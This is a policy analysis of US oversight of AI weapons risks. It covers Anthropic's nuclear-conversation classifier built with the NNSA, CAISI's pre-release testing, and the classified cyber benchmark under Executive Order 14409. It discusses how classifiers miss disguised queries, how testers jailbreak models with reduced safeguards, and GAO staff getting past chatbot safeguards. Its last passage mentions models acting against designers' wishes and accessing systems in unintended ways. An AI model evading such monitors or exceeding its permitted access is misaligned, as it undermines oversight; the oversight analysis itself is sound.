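By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Even a perfectly accurate filter can't catch conversations it doesn't check. If the company had checked a random tenth of the million hypothetical conversations, it would have flagged about ten of the 100 concerning ones. Someone who had several concerning conversations would be more likely to be noticed than someone who had only one.

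The first published false positives came from live traffic. News from the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic says it corrected the mistake with hierarchical summarisation, a further step that reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that people were discussing the news.

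A second step of this kind is a sensible response to the base-rate problem. If it cleared 99% of the 10,000 false alarms in the example and kept all 95 correct flags, about 100 false alarms would remain, and roughly half of the remaining flags would be correct. The two steps together would do as well as a single filter with a 0.01% false-positive rate. But the second step could also clear a real attacker who had a good cover story, and Anthropic has not published figures for how often it clears real attackers or fails to clear false alarms.

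The evidence that the classifier catches harmful conversations in live traffic is an anecdote. The classifier flagged prompts that some Anthropic red teamers were using to test Claude, without knowing that the classifier was running. This is better evidence than a test in which everyone knows what is being measured. However, the prompts were meant to look concerning, and Anthropic does not say how many there were or whether the classifier missed any.

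Anthropic gives no example of the classifier catching a member of the public who was trying to develop a weapon. Such people may be extremely rare, or the filter may be missing them. Reading a sample of unflagged conversations would not help much to determine which. In the hypothetical example, the filter missed five conversations out of a million, so a reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged ones would probably find none of the five. Planting disguised test conversations in live traffic would be more informative, and the episode with the red teamers was an accidental test of this kind. If Anthropic ran such tests regularly, with prompts that NNSA specialists had written to evade the filter, it could publish a detection rate for difficult cases without revealing the prompts.

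Anthropic concluded from its early experience that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic. The published evidence shows only that the classifier catches some overt attempts and makes some mistakes about news, and that a later step can correct at least some of them.

### Khlaaf's objections

In October 2025, Wired published *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon. Will It Work?* The main critic in the article was Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises AI companies. She made two objections.

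Khlaaf argued that the project rests on an unproven assumption that a model will acquire nuclear weapons abilities without training on sensitive nuclear material. If Claude was never trained on such material, a red team may get nothing dangerous out of it because the model lacks the knowledge, so the result would not show that the red team's questions were thorough. In her view, a classifier built on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would not be much of a safeguard.

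An Anthropic spokesperson replied that much of the company's safety work prepares for risks that future models may pose, and that the classifier is an example. The company said that working with the NNSA allows it to assess the risks properly and build safeguards against misuse.

Khlaaf is right about the red teaming, because an uneventful test of a model that lacks nuclear weapons knowledge is little evidence that the test works. The objection is weaker against the classifier, because a filter can correctly recognise a dangerous question even if the model would have answered it with nonsense. According to Anthropic, the red teaming informed the indicators, but the NNSA wrote them, and the agency knows which questions matter regardless of what Claude can answer.

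If Claude has no useful answer to give, stopping the question prevents no harm, and the filter's main benefit is detecting that someone is asking. Anthropic largely accepts this in its reply, since it defends the classifier as a precaution. This is reasonable, because it is safer to have the filter ready before a model becomes dangerous than to start building it afterwards. But Anthropic gives no evidence in the reply that later models will become dangerous in this way.

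It is uncertain whether they could. Neither Khlaaf nor the public can see the NNSA's findings, and a developer cannot lawfully train a model on Restricted Data without authorisation. But the 1979 magazine article drew on public sources, and the government still went to court to stop it. A model trained on far more text than any journalist has read might combine public facts in the same way, or it might combine them wrongly and sound just as confident. The NNSA is well placed to say which is more likely, but saying so might reveal sensitive information.

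Khlaaf also questioned whether largely unregulated private companies should be given national security data of this kind. According to the published account of the list, the NNSA kept the classified information and gave Anthropic a version written for sharing, so the engineers who built the filter did not need bomb designs. If the arrangement worked as the company describes it, it exposed much less than her objection suggests. Outsiders have to rely on the participants' account, though, and each further list, correction or joint test would give the company a little more information.

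Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) had made a broader argument earlier that year in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which predates the classifier and mainly concerns military uses of AI. They accuse AI companies of borrowing terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety cases" from established engineering and emptying them of their meaning. Drawing on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, they also argue that nobody can call a system safe until society has agreed how much risk it will accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the ordinary risks of life. He also held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and let others decide whether they are acceptable.

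Anthropic gave no target for its classifier's detection rate. It said that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance" between refusing coursework and assisting bad actors, but it did not say what rate of misses or false alarms would have been unacceptable, or who would decide. The NNSA's involvement helps somewhat, since it is a public agency. In the published account, the agency supplied indicators and checked labels, but nothing suggests that it set a standard for the classifier to meet.

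### Whether other developers followed

Anthropic presented the project as a blueprint and said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The software may well be easy to copy, but another company would also need the indicators and, if it wanted the same checks, time from NNSA specialists.

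More than a year later, no other developer appears to have publicly said that it has adopted the method. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 update discusses nuclear safeguards, including classifiers that flag keywords, removing certain information from models, and restricting what is public about nuclear sites. It links to Anthropic's account of its classifier but does not report that any member has adopted it. The update also describes substantial uncertainty about which further measures are needed and which industry should take them. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about their filters, so some may have built one without announcing it.

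The forum's priorities may partly explain the slow response. The experts at its workshops on theft and sabotage worried that AI could piece together public information about a site's layout and supply chain, help plan an attack, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. A person doing these things might never mention a weapon. The NNSA's indicators concern weapons development, so a classifier based on them could easily miss someone asking about shift patterns and delivery routes.

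The forum and the NNSA also handled secrecy differently. The forum wants tests that require no sensitive or classified information. Any member could run such tests, but they cannot cover weapon design. The NNSA took classified knowledge and extracted a part it could share. This approach can cover weapon design, but each company that wants to use it needs the agency's cooperation.

No new test results for the classifier appear to have been published since August 2025, nor any count of the conversations it has flagged. Anthropic does publish accounts of other misuse, such as *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which presents case studies of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. Even a few totals for the nuclear classifier would help, such as how many conversations it had checked, how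 many it had flagged and how many flags were upheld on review. These totals would not reveal any indicator or identify any user.

In early 2026, during a dispute over military uses of Claude (covered in a later section), President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which put the partnership in doubt. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The result of the review does not appear to be public. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but it would have no one to revise the indicators or check new labels against classified knowledge as its models improve.

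## CAISI's agreements with five developers: testing models before release

CAISI tests models from several companies for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, whereas the NNSA worked with one company on one kind of weapon. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its testers can work with versions of the companies' models that the public never sees, but they keep most of their findings private. CAISI has published little about biology and apparently no result of its own about chemical weapons, so outsiders can't use its work to check what the companies say about their models.

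### From two agreements to five

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest ways to make them safer. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024) described as "non-legally binding" in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

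In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the testing continued. He told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not mention nuclear weapons, perhaps because the Energy Department already handled them.

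Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated its two original agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that both partnerships were continuing. The administration did not disclose the agreements' details, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, so outsiders know about the agreements mainly from press releases and one set of slides.

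Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that the Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website within weeks, without explanation. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on testing, which the next section covers. Hindustan Times also ran the Journal's story, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Neither Transformer nor the Journal reports that any of the agreements ended. By late October, the administration had renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most accounts of its testing use the older name.

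### How a test runs

In March 2026, NIST (2026) showed its advisory committee slides listing what CAISI gets from a memorandum with a developer: privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service. Testers need the waiver because they have to try to "jailbreak" a model, which means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, and companies generally forbid users to do this.

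Developers also "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, according to NIST. The testers then have limited time before the company releases the model.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* is the fullest public account of such a test. The American and British institutes ran the test together in late 2024. The testers asked the model questions, usually had another model mark the answers, and then had a person who knew the right answers check the marking. They also gave o1 software tools and set it tasks that took many steps. Scientific experts watched it work and examined its strengths and weaknesses in more detail.

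CAISI gets specialist knowledge from other agencies, mostly through the TRAINS Taskforce. The institute set up the taskforce in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, who came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Department of Homeland Security; the National Institutes of Health; and the Energy Department, with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The members are supposed to develop tests together, run joint red-teaming exercises and assess risks. The taskforce also passes findings to national security officials who can use them.

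It is hard to tell how much the national laboratories have contributed. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that it had joined the taskforce (PNNL, 2024), but that does not show that it tested anything. In its account of the o1 test, NIST thanked experts from the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency for help with hacking, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security for help with biology, but it did not credit any national laboratory. The taskforce was only a month old by then, so the laboratories may have joined too late to take part.

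The newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings, whereas in June 2025 Lutnick described CAISI's job as leading "unclassified evaluations". In a classified setting, an expert could compare a model's answer with a secret assessment of the problems a foreign weapons programme had failed to solve. NIST has not said whether anyone has run a biological or chemical test this way.

After testing, CAISI gives its results privately to the developer, which then decides what to change, if anything. OpenAI received the o1 findings before it released the model.

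Testing a model before release can underestimate its abilities. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and the testers had to work around both problems. They warned that a better-tuned version might do better on many of the tests. They called their findings preliminary and made no claims about other versions, including the one OpenAI later released to the public.

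### Why testers need two versions of a model

When a released chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a virus, a tester learns that its safeguards worked on that question, but not whether the model could have answered correctly. A version with reduced safeguards will usually answer, and an expert can then grade the answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers ask both versions 100 hazardous questions. The reduced-safeguard model answers 70 correctly, while the released model answers three and refuses the rest. The 70 correct answers show how much hazardous information the safeguards need to withhold, and how much someone could get by stealing the model or finding a reliable way past its filters. The three answers show how well the safeguards work against someone who asks directly.

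Officials who saw only the released model's score might conclude that the model knew very little. If they saw only the reduced-safeguard model's score, they might demand restrictions that the company already had. If the reduced-safeguard model had answered only three questions correctly, the safeguards would have had little dangerous knowledge to protect. Heidy Khlaaf's objection to the nuclear filter is similar.

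The released model's score also depends on how hard the testers try to disguise their questions, as a real attacker would. The testers may have to repeat these tests after release, because a company can change its filters without changing the underlying model, as Anthropic did with its nuclear classifier. Measurements of what the model itself knows stay valid longer.

Some testers outside government also get models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI turned off its biological content filter for a pre-release assessment by SecureBio, the non-profit that helped to reanalyse the Active Site trial. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a variant of the model that the group calls "railfree". This variant did better than any earlier model on one of SecureBio's biosecurity exercises, although its approach would have been inconvenient for a real attacker. SecureBio published both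 a summary and a full report. CAISI may well have tested the same model, but it has published nothing comparable.

Anyone can test a released model without the company's agreement. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) that its staff had got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots and obtained usable plans for conventional attacks. GAO's tests did not cover biological or chemical weapons, for which some companies have added special filters, so the results don't show whether those filters would work.

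### What is public about the 40 evaluations

In May 2026, CAISI announced a total of more than 40 evaluations and said that some of the models were still unreleased. The total also appears to include assessments after release and other research, and the announcement does not break it down by company, subject or result.

CAISI's 40 evaluations work out to about two a month if it started counting when it signed the first agreements. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, nearly a fifth of CAISI's annual budget, so few of the 40 evaluations can have been uplift trials.

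The American institute tested o1's biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks, taken from an existing question set called LAB-Bench (NIST, 2024). o1 did about as well as the best of the four comparison models, which were two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did better when the testers gave it access to bioinformatics software, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

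The improvement with software is the more useful finding, because it suggests that testing a model alone can miss part of what a user could do with it. But the questions concerned ordinary research. The British institute ran its own biological tests and chose not to publish the results. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

NIST says that the agreements lead to "voluntary product improvements". The clearest public example is in computer security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described a year of joint work. CyberScoop's summary of it said that the institutes had studied ChatGPT's abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. The specific findings it attributed to CAISI were two new security vulnerabilities, which OpenAI then fixed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* likewise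 presents the work as a way to protect companies from AI security risks such as hackers. No public account appears to attribute a product change to a biological or chemical finding by CAISI.

CAISI may have made such findings and shared them privately, but it has had little chance to publish them since June 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out the new executive order, although its internal testing continued. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It still wasn't publishing when the Associated Press checked in November.

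The order to stop can't fully explain the lack of published detail. In the eighteen months between the o1 report and the order, CAISI apparently published no biological result more detailed than that report's. It had some reason for caution, since an attacker could use a precise account of where a model helps with a pathogen to work out what to ask. But CAISI could have named the models it tested for biological risk, or reported whether their developers made changes afterwards, without revealing such information.

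### The evidence on chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are one of CAISI's stated priorities, and NIST's slides list chemistry among the subjects of its national security tests. The main public evidence to which CAISI contributed is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI announced in October 2026.

Scale developed DualChem under a separate research agreement signed with CAISI in February 2025, so it is not one of the tests the five developers agreed to. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government had chosen the subject. Government experts also advised on the scope of the questions and how to categorise them.

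The questions cover laboratory chemistry, such as designing, making and purifying a molecule and checking the result. Chemists wrote them so that the same answer could help an honest researcher or someone with harmful plans. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and that the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one.

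That is a gain of 16 percentage points, but it is unclear how much of it is uplift, because Sehwag's summary does not mention whether the people without a model could search the internet. The participants were also not beginners, although Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain. If their questions were as hard as those in the full set, people with a model did no better than an average model working alone. Novices in the computer-based biology study also failed to get everything they could out of their models.

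Scale also found that models often answered questions that they had recognised could have a harmful use. The questions are ambiguous by design, and a model that refused all of them would be useless to chemists. A more serious problem is that the models' judgements of a question's sensitivity agreed only weakly with experts' judgements. A model that can't tell a routine purification from a worrying one will refuse the wrong questions, however strict its developer makes it.

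DualChem is weak evidence on whether AI would help anyone carry out a chemical attack, because its laboratory questions do not cover producing an agent in quantity or spreading it. A trial by Gupta and colleagues tested this more directly and found no material uplift for chemical plans, but Amazon and a private firm ran it without CAISI.

Fenkell gave one good reason for a government to own tests like these. Once a test circulates widely, a model may do well on it because the questions were in its training data, which is why Scale withheld DualChem's questions. A government agency can keep its questions secret for years and use them on every company's models, so the scores stay comparable. But a secret test is useful to the public only if the agency publishes the scores.

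### The developers' own ratings

Without government results, the public has to rely on what the companies say about their own models. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes, and more capable people, such as a team with expert support and a moderate budget.

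In its June 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Both can be true, because a model could save a skilled team months of work on a known weapon without enabling it to make a new one. But where to draw the line between the two kinds of help is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic both drew it and decided which side the model was on. In September, the company placed Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2.

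OpenAI's own scale has a "High" rating for biology and chemistry, which roughly matches CB-1 and means the model could give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known weapon. OpenAI first treated a product as High in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and did the same with GPT-5 the following month. It described the ChatGPT agent rating as a precaution, because it did not have definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

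CAISI has not publicly confirmed any of these ratings, though it may have agreed or disagreed with the companies in private. The o1 result is older than all of them, and it compared o1 with other models rather than with a threshold. Anthropic released the card for Mythos 5 in the same month that officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors that the companies choose. That overlooks CAISI's private work, but it is a fair description of what the public can check.

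When a company gives its own model a high rating as a precaution, it takes on extra burdens, so it has little reason to exaggerate. A claim that a model has not reached the next level, such as Anthropic's "not CB-2", needs more checking, because a higher rating would normally mean stricter safeguards and perhaps a delayed release.

Government knowledge would also be most useful here. A company can hire biologists to judge whether a model helps with a known pathogen. Knowing what secret weapons programmes have tried and where they got stuck would make it easier to judge whether a model would help a capable group make something new. CAISI can ask people with access to this information, and could publish a one-sentence opinion on a company's rating without revealing any of it.

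### A voluntary arrangement

As publicly described, the agreements don't require a developer to submit a particular model, wait for the test results or act on them. CAISI can't block a release. Transformer argues that America's system for vetting models therefore "has little influence over real outcomes".

There is still a good case for keeping testing voluntary, partly because it is faster to set up. A licensing system would need a law, a definition of what counts as passing and an appeals process for companies. The institute signed its first agreements at the end of August 2024 and had finished testing o1 before OpenAI released it in early December. NIST says it drafted the newer agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology. A licensing rule written around the models of 2024 would already be out of date.

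Voluntary testing may also make companies more candid. A developer that hands over a model without its safeguards shows the government the worst its product can do. It will do this more willingly, and discuss weaknesses more openly, if the results stay confidential and can't delay a launch. OpenAI appears to value the arrangement, since it has urged officials to preserve CAISI and give it more resources. A sceptic could reply that companies naturally prefer a tester that can't block a release.

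The arrangement is also legally safer for both sides. Testers have written permission to attack the model, and in a classified setting they can keep dangerous transcripts off the company's servers, as in the NNSA's tests. Because CAISI can only make suggestions, it is less likely to end up ordering a company to change what its model says, which might violate the First Amendment.

Outsiders can't tell when a company isn't cooperating. A developer could skip a test, submit a model two days before launch or provide a version that performs worse than the one it sells. CAISI could correct much of this problem by publishing a list of the models it had tested, with the dates and whether it had received a version with reduced safeguards. The list would contain nothing useful to an attacker, and outsiders would notice if a model were missing.

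The government has other ways to restrict a model. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The article does not connect the order to any CAISI test. But CAISI is part of the same department, and a company that has seen such an order may consider more carefully what it shows the testers.

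CAISI's position within the government is also unsettled. The White House pushed out one director, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some hope this will bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that officials will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry.

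Closer White House control could also undermine the best argument for voluntary testing, which is that companies have reason to be candid with a small technical agency that can't punish them. They would be less willing to be candid if they thought the results would go straight to officials who can restrict their products, and the present agreements allow them to stop sharing their models.

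## Executive Order 14409: classified benchmarks for cyber capability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers show the government their most capable models before release. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify, and the director of the NSA makes the main decision. The White House designed this scheme itself, when CAISI had already been testing unreleased models for well over a year. The order doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Officials could copy its procedure for them, but it would suit nuclear weapons much better than biological ones.

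### From a secret test to early access

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the order as a response to Mythos and other powerful models, which would explain the order's focus on hacking.

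The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a scheme including a classified benchmark to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work, while CAISI's parent body, NIST, is only consulted. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

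A developer can ask whether a model is covered while still building it. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners", who get the model early. A bank or a power company could use that time to find and fix weaknesses in its own software before criminals have the same tool.

The 30 days come before trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before its public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November. The order sets no minimum period for government access and doesn't specify how long partners have the model before its public release.

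It also gives officials no new power to act on what they find. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. A developer could therefore stay out of the scheme, or take part and release a model despite an alarming result.

### Why the administration wanted it short and voluntary

An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands-on AI oversight* (2026). It would also have given CAISI a formal mandate and required the most advanced developers to report to the government, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying he worried it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Silicon Valley's allies in the administration had lobbied against the draft, arguing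 that it repeated the approach of the Biden order Trump had revoked.

In the signed version, the administration says it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

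Competition is a serious argument for a short review. Leading models go out of date quickly, so a developer that waited 90 days might release a model that its rivals, including Chinese companies outside the scheme, had already overtaken.

The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that it could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details of leading models could become a target for attackers.

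It is also debatable how voluntary the scheme is. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to two events from the weeks when officials were drafting the details: an export-control order that shut down Anthropic's leading models for nineteen days, and a restricted two-week rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. She thinks developers probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. The licensing clause limits what officials can do under this part of the order but not their other powers, so a company that has seen the government shut down a rival's models may not feel free to refuse.

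### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 60-day deadline. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government had no duty to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

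Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials briefed a wider group of companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that any company left out of the briefing would face a complicated choice about joining. In Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Representative Lori Trahan argues that this work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

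Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people who described it to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. The review involves various officials rather than a single office. The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download and alter.

The White House also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This should make the tests more accurate, since CAISI had struggled with an early version of o1. But it leaves developers less time to fix any problems the testers find.

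In late August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency was discussing access with developers. He did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model or whether the scheme was fully running, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

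### Whether the scheme covers more than hacking

The order names only cyber capability. Lawyers at DLA Piper (2026) wrote that "similar mechanisms could emerge" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but no later order or public guidance is known to have created one. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that gives the Energy Secretary a role in securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the memorandum mentions no tests for weapons knowledge. Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September, directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

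The unpublished framework may be broader than the order. Axios' sources said it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks", without clearly defining either term. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would fit that description. But the order provides only for a cyber benchmark, so officials would need a different test to judge such a model.

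CAISI already tests for biological and chemical risks under its separate agreements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI innovation and security executive order* (2026) suggests that the new scheme may build on CAISI's evaluations. If it does, biological tests may already be happening alongside the cyber ones, but outsiders can't tell whether they are.

### What a secret threshold protects and hides

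Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and a model is covered if it completes 60. If the NSA published the tasks and the threshold, a developer could adjust its model to complete only 58, and hostile governments would learn which abilities worry the agency most. Secrecy prevents both, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether 60 is a sensible threshold, whether the tasks measure anything useful, or whether officials excused a favoured company whose model completed 65.

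De Mooy accepts that some of this should stay secret, but she would publish the threshold. She compares this to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered its rules and kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review. They could also base the threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model, as the previous federal threshold did at 10²⁶ operations. A developer knows this figure before training starts but can't predict its score on a secret test.

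De Mooy acknowledges that the figure is only a rough screen, because a developer can make a model much more capable after training with little extra computation. She also wants a right of appeal, automatic permission to release a model when the review period ends, and yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what outcome. The statistics would be the easiest to provide, since publishing them would reveal nothing about the test.

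The choice of trusted partners is also secret. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for it. De Mooy says that about 100 organisations have early access, but nobody has published how they qualified. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that officials could use the power to choose partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

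### An outside assessor

In the proposal *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects mainly that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors.

The order is less clear than that. It has the director decide on the threshold, but doesn't specify who judges whether a particular model meets it, only that developers can "engage the Federal Government" to find out. Axios' report that various officials take part in reviews also suggests a wider group. But they all work for the same administration, so Liu is right that the scheme has no outside check.

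Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as assessors. These are privately run organizations that work mainly for a government sponsor, and her examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use. She also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

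FFRDCs would be independent of the developers but not of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already has contracts with them. A centre might therefore hesitate to tell the NSA director that the threshold is wrong. It could still find broken tasks or marking errors, and its staff would have less reason to hesitate to report them.

Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but she considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The arrangement would therefore be quicker to set up, but each assessment would still take time. If a centre needed ten days to test a model and the agencies needed five to review its report, that would take up half of the 30 days. Having the centre check the benchmark once or twice a year, instead of testing every model, would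 avoid most of the delay but would not catch a mistake about a particular model.

### How the design would fit other weapons

A secret benchmark is easiest to justify for nuclear weapon design, because the correct answers are Restricted Data and hardly anyone outside government could lawfully check the results, even if officials wanted them to. The NNSA has already tested Claude in a top secret environment. But the order's section on testing does not name the Energy Department, so officials would have to give the decision to someone there instead of the NSA director.

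Secrecy would do more harm in biology, where many of the experts are university and company scientists without security clearances. Experts also disagree about what counts as dangerous. In the Amazon study, the security reviewers thought the AI-assisted biological plans were much more likely to work than the scientists did. If the threshold were secret, one official could choose between such views without anyone else knowing that experts had disagreed.

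Outside experts can also correct mistakes, as Rodriguez and colleagues did when they reanalysed the Active Site trial. Far fewer outside experts would have read the trial if it had been classified.

People who test models on biology still need to keep their questions secret, but they could publish the scores, as Scale AI did with its chemistry benchmark. Scientists without security clearances could write and check the questions in confidence, and the government could publish the threshold along with the scores.

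The 30-day limit would also be a problem for a biological review. Testers can run many hacking tasks automatically, because software can check whether an attack worked. But Active Site's participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, nearly twice the time the order allows, not counting recruitment and analysis. A 30-day biological review would have to rely on questions and computer exercises, with separate laboratory trials to check whether those predict what people can do in practice.

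Early access for trusted partners would also achieve less. A software company may be able to fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but immunizing a population against a new pathogen takes more than a month. Vaccine developers and companies that screen DNA orders might benefit from a head start, but most people's protection would depend on the AI developer adding better safeguards before release, which the order does not let officials require.

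A biological scheme that kept the exclusion of open models would also have a serious gap, because testing before release matters most for these models. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the developer can't withdraw it.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), published by the Czech news site iDNES.cz, lists four commitments: internal controls to monitor what models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding.

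The reported terms concern models that act against their designers' wishes, rather than people who misuse models. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the auditors will assess whether systems work as intended, and the companies will try to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could confirm both without finding out whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

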